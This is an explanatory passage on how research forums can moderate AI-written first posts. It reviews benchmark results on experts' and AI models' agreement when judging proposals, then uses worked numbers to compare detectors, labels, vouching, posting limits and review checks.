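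Before discussion, two researchers preferred the same proposal in a comparison only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't help. After researchers discussed the proposals in pairs, their overall agreement with researchers from the other pair was 49%. Agreement was clearly higher, at 68%, only for judgements made with strong confidence after discussion, which covered just 65 of 353 comparisons.

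Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgements with a gap of at least two points between the proposals. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. These pairs are unusually clear cases, so experts probably agree less often about ordinary disputes.

The researchers may have had too little time. They spent 90 minutes scoring 15 proposals and another hour discussing them, or about ten minutes per proposal. A reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that this wasn't enough for a considered opinion. But even these quick judgements took about 90 hours of researchers' time in total. If a forum had four experts each spend ten minutes on every disputed critique, 100 critiques a month would take about 67 hours of their time.

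AI models did worse on the 92 pairs. Claude Fable 5 was the best of the 19 that Baig and colleagues tested, at 60%. The best of 19 models guessing independently would also be expected to score about 60%. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it used more reasoning, and it reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which suggests it wasn't merely lucky.

Those figures imply that Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on only about four of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Models tended to favour the proposal that answered the question more directly, despite instructions not to focus on this. Some also changed their preference considerably when the two proposals swapped places. The bias towards direct answers would be a serious problem in an AI filter for critiques, because a fluent critique can address a paper's topic closely and still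 be wrong.

Baig and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance on this test, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

TASTE doesn't directly measure how well anyone can judge criticism. A critique usually points to something specific, which makes it easier to check than a whole proposal. The benchmark also treats the researchers' preferences as the correct answers, and those preferences may be wrong. Still, a moderator deciding whether a critic is right to be pessimistic about a proposed safety method faces much the same difficulty as the ten researchers did.

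A moderator could hope to settle only some of the disagreements in the recorded discussions. About 37% arose because someone had misread a proposal, found it confusing, didn't know about earlier work or was unsure how well it answered the question. Quotations, references and a short exchange with the author could clear up many of these. Another 44% arose because researchers expected different experimental results or gave different weight to qualities such as importance and novelty. For those disputes, a forum should ask two experts to discuss the critique, then publish both verdicts and how confident each expert is. This would help readers more than asking a moderator or an AI to declare a winner.

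## Choosing a set of measures for one forum: an example with numbers

In this example, an invented research forum requires a moderator to approve each account's first post before it appears. We assume that the forum receives 1,000 first posts a week, 400 written by LLMs and 600 by people, and that a moderator needs five minutes to read each one. Reading them all takes 1,000 × 5 / 60, or about 83 hours a week, which is roughly two full-time jobs.

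### How realistic the starting figures are

A thousand posts a week is a lot for a small forum. In mid-2025, Raemon wrote in *Raemon's Shortform* that LessWrong's moderators had about 30 new users to process on a typical morning, and sometimes 60. Thirty a day is roughly 210 a week, or 17.5 hours of work at five minutes each. Raemon thought the team rejected more than half of them as LLM text, and probably more than three-quarters. A colleague's table pointed to a lower average, nearer eight AI-written posts a day, not counting comments. The two figures may not cover quite the same users, and new users pile up when moderators put off processing them. It is therefore safer for a moderator to count the queue for a couple of weeks than to rely on an impression of it.

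The assumed AI share of 40% lies between very different published figures. engrXiv's *Wrap of 2025* (2025) reports that the engineering preprint server declined roughly half of its submissions after a surge of AI spam that could pass a casual glance. The problem was much smaller in biology at that time. *AI content is tainting preprints* (Price, 2025) reports that bioRxiv and medRxiv together turned away more than ten formulaic, possibly AI-generated manuscripts a day, a little over 4% of the about 7,000 submissions they received each month.

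The figure of five minutes per post is harder to check. The former arXiv moderator who spent 30 seconds on each paper was mainly deciding whether it belonged there. Judging whether a newcomer has done any thinking takes longer, and the time is probably rising. In *The future of comments is lies*, aphyr reports getting more spam and needing longer to check each message. Raemon later described a new kind of submission from people who have spent months on machine-learning experiments with ChatGPT. These posts sound plausible at a glance, and moderators disagreed about a couple of them.

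The calculations below use the original figures of 1,000 first posts a week, 40% and five minutes. A forum with 200 first posts a week can divide the weekly totals by five.

### Adding a detector

Now assume a detector catches 90% of the AI-written posts and wrongly flags 1% of the human ones, and the forum automatically removes every flagged post. The forum then removes 360 AI-written posts and six human ones. Reading the other 634 takes 53 hours, so the forum saves 30 hours a week but loses six honest newcomers.

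This looks much worse if half of the 600 human posts are AI-polished and the detector flags 20% of those. The number of honest people removed is then

300 × 1% + 300 × 20% = 63.

About one in seven removed posts now comes from an honest author. Reading time falls to 48 hours because fewer honest posts are left to read, so a moderator who looked only at the hours would wrongly think the detector had improved.

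The 20% is a cautious assumption. In Saha and colleagues' tests, Pangram flagged about 3% of carefully polished reviews, but about 20% when people gave the LLM looser instructions. Newcomers who have never read the forum's rules may well give looser instructions too.

### Three alternatives on the same inputs

To compare other measures, we also need to know how well moderators judge what they read. We assume that they recognise 80% of AI-written posts and never reject an honest one. The second assumption is optimistic. In *LW moderation* (2023), a LessWrong moderator describes the job as a trade-off between wrong acceptances and wrong rejections, and expects to make both.

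With labels, the forum publishes every post and marks those the detector flags. Moderators handle only disputes. If all 63 wrongly labelled authors complain and each complaint takes ten minutes, moderators spend 10.5 hours on them. All 400 AI-written posts appear, 40 of them without a label.

The work moves to readers. If ten people each spend a minute on every AI-written post before giving up, they lose a total of 67 hours a week. Putting the label in the list of posts, where people decide what to open, could cut this to about seven hours, because readers could skip the 360 labelled posts. A daily reader of the EA Forum asked for this in *Wholly AI-generated posts should not be allowed on the EA Forum*, after finding 15 to 20 new posts a day, many of them AI-written and from new accounts. The reader wanted to give real newcomers a chance but couldn't tell who they were. In the replies, someone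 who works more than 60 hours a week and drafts with chatbots said that hostility to AI text discouraged them from posting. So labels can drive honest people away, though the table below doesn't include this effect.

(The EA Forum itself doesn't save the reading time. According to the *EA Forum LLM-use policy* (2026), moderators still review every new user's first post or comment, and they move weak posts off the front page.)

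**Vouching.** Assume that requiring an established member to vouch turns away 80% of AI-written posts and 20% of honest newcomers. Moderators then read 80 AI-written posts and 480 human ones, which takes 47 hours. The forum loses 120 honest people, almost twice as many as with the detector. The 20% is a guess, because arXiv hasn't said how many people its endorsement rule keeps out. Vouching would lose fewer honest newcomers than the detector only if it turned away less than 10.5% of them. Members would also spend 93 hours vouching, at ten minutes for each of the 560 posts, which is more time than moderators would need to read every post.

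A forum could limit each new account to one post a week until its first post is approved. LessWrong starts new users at one post a week and three comments a day, and loosens the comment limit as they gain karma. The effect depends on how many posts each account sends. If the 400 AI-written posts come from 200 accounts sending two each, honest newcomers send one each, and nobody returns after a rejection, the limit removes 200 AI-written posts and leaves 67 hours of reading. If every AI-written post comes from its own account, the limit doesn't reduce the reading.

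A forum should be careful about extending the approval period. The Rubin Observatory's astronomy forum responded to bot spam by requiring approval for a newcomer's first five posts, according to *New user permissions and availability of posts*. The forum says it has many moderators to do this. In our example, if each week's 600 honest newcomers each wrote four more posts, moderators would spend an extra 200 hours a week reading them.

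The last row of the table combines the limit with a moderator's check of the posts the detector flags. With the limit in place, the detector flags 180 AI-written posts and 63 human ones. A moderator spends a minute on each flagged post instead of removing it automatically, and gives it a full reading if it describes something specific that the author seems to have done or noticed. We assume that 42 of the 63 human posts and 18 of the 180 AI-written ones get a full reading.

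| Measure | Moderator hours a week | AI-written posts admitted | Honest people excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 83 | 80 | 0 |
| Detector removes flagged posts | 48 | 8 | 63 |
| Labels without removal | 11 | 400, of which 360 labelled | 0, but 63 wrongly labelled |
| Vouching | 47 | 16 | 120 |
| One post a week until approval | 67 | 40 | 0 |
| Limit, detector and one-minute look | 55 | 8 | 21 |

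The combination takes about seven hours more than automatic removal and keeps 42 more honest newcomers, or roughly ten minutes for each one. That seems well worth the time. If the limit has no effect because every AI-written post comes from a separate account, the combination takes 62 hours and admits 15 AI-written posts, but it still excludes only 21 honest people.

### Which assumption matters most

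Automatic removal saves moderators time but also removes honest newcomers, so we can compare the time saved with the number of honest people removed. With the original assumptions, the detector removes 423 posts that moderators would have taken 2,115 minutes to read. Dividing that time by the 63 honest people removed gives about 34 minutes saved per honest person.

| Assumption changed | AI-written posts removed | Honest people removed | Minutes saved per honest person |
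|---|---|---|---|
| None | 360 | 63 | 34 |
| LLMs wrote 75% of posts | 675 | 26 | 134 |
| LLMs wrote 4% of posts | 36 | 101 | 7 |
| Detector flags 3% of polished posts | 360 | 12 | 155 |
| Detector flags 40% of polished posts | 360 | 123 | 20 |
| Reading takes 30 seconds | 360 | 63 | 3 |

If a forum would spend up to an hour of moderators' time to keep one honest newcomer, it should reject automatic removal under the original assumptions, but accept it if LLMs write three-quarters of the posts or if the detector flags only 3% of polished posts.

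The AI share changes the answer most, by a factor of about 20 between the lowest and highest published figures. When the share is 4%, the detector removes nearly three honest people for each AI-written post, so a biology forum that copied LessWrong's automatic rejection could badly harm itself, even with the same software. Reading time changes the answer by a factor of ten between 30 seconds and five minutes, but a moderator can easily measure it. The detector's error rate on polished posts changes the answer by a factor of about eight, and it is easier to overlook because vendors usually advertise the rate for unaided writing.

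The number of posts doesn't affect these ratios, but whether the forum has to make the exchange depends on it. With 20 volunteer hours a week, moderators can read 240 first posts, so they don't need a detector. *LW moderation* similarly argued that a site can have lenient standards when it has few newcomers, but may have to reject some good posts to avoid being overwhelmed when it gets ten times as many.

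### What to do first

The cheapest and least harmful measures should come first. A moderator can stop at whichever step brings the reading within the hours available.

1. **Count for two weeks.** Record each first post, the account it came from, the minutes it took and the decision. Have two moderators read the same 100 posts closely to estimate the AI share, which gives a margin of error of about ten percentage points.
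2. **Limit new accounts to one post a week.** This costs honest newcomers little, since few of them have two good posts ready in their first week. If the two-week count shows one AI-written post per account, skip this step.
3. **Test the detector on the forum's own writing.** Ask members for 50 posts that they wrote and then polished with an LLM. A detector that flags 20% of such posts will flag about ten, and one that flags 3% will flag one or two. Run it on several hundred posts from before ChatGPT as well.
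4. **Use the detector to sort the queue.** Give flagged posts the one-minute look. Detectors sometimes misclassify individual documents in both directions, as Pew Research Center's *How much of the internet is written with AI* (2026) points out, so moderators should also read some unflagged posts in full however short of time they are.
5. **Publish the rejected posts with reasons.** LessWrong does this so that outsiders can catch its mistakes. *[New] Rejected Content Section* admits that the moderators' judgement is fallible and that they often disagree with each other. Public rejection can embarrass people, so a forum could leave out the author's name.
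6. **Remove posts automatically only if the queue is still too long.** Start with a high threshold and tell authors how to get a person to look. LessWrong watched its incoming posts for a few months before deciding to lower its threshold.

Labels can replace the sixth step on a forum whose readers would rather choose for themselves. Vouching works better as a way to move up the queue than as a condition of entry, because newcomers without a sponsor still get an answer, just later than those with one.

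### Signs that a measure is failing

Each month, someone who didn't make the original decisions should read 50 removed posts chosen at random. With the combined measures, the detector and the one-minute look exclude 21 honest people and 162 AI-written posts, so a sample should contain about six posts from honest people. If it contains 15, the moderator should stop rejecting posts after one minute and read the flagged ones in full until someone finds the cause.

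A growing backlog of flagged posts is another bad sign. arXiv's scientific director told CERN Courier that its own growing backlog puts "a major strain" on staff and volunteers. If the detector flags more posts but moderators don't reject more, it is just giving them extra work.

If the number of new accounts jumps while posts per account fall to one, the same people are probably opening more accounts, and the limit has failed. The limit can also fail by driving newcomers away. *LW moderation* raises the concern that some rate limits were "80% of a ban" without feeling like one to the moderators who set them. To check for this, the forum can count how many newcomers post again after hitting the limit and compare that with how many kept posting before the limit existed.

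Labels need a different check, because people don't leave the forum when labelling goes wrong. The moderator can ask a few trusted members to rate posts with the labels hidden, then compare the votes on labelled and unlabelled posts that they rated equally good. If the labelled posts score much lower, readers are judging the label. Many label disputes from second-language writers would point to the same problem.

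### When to review the rules

The first review should come after four weeks, when the forum will have about 4,000 decisions to examine, and later ones every three months. A new version of the detector, a doubling of first posts, or a sudden change in the share of posts the detector flags should trigger an immediate review. In each case, the moderator should repeat the test with posts polished by the LLMs members are using at the time.

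It also helps to write down in advance what would change the policy. The *EA Forum LLM-use policy* lists two such conditions: a growing share of low-effort AI posts, and valued authors finding the site less worthwhile. A forum could add numerical conditions, such as dropping automatic removal if it removes posts by more than 30 honest people a week.

Emergency measures need an end date. In November 2025, SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI, whoever had written them, to relieve its moderators and give itself time to write a policy. The pause lasted about three months (Cohen, 2026) and must have turned away some honest researchers, but they could submit elsewhere. A newcomer whose first post is rejected may never try again, so a forum that closes its queue should announce the reopening date on the same day.
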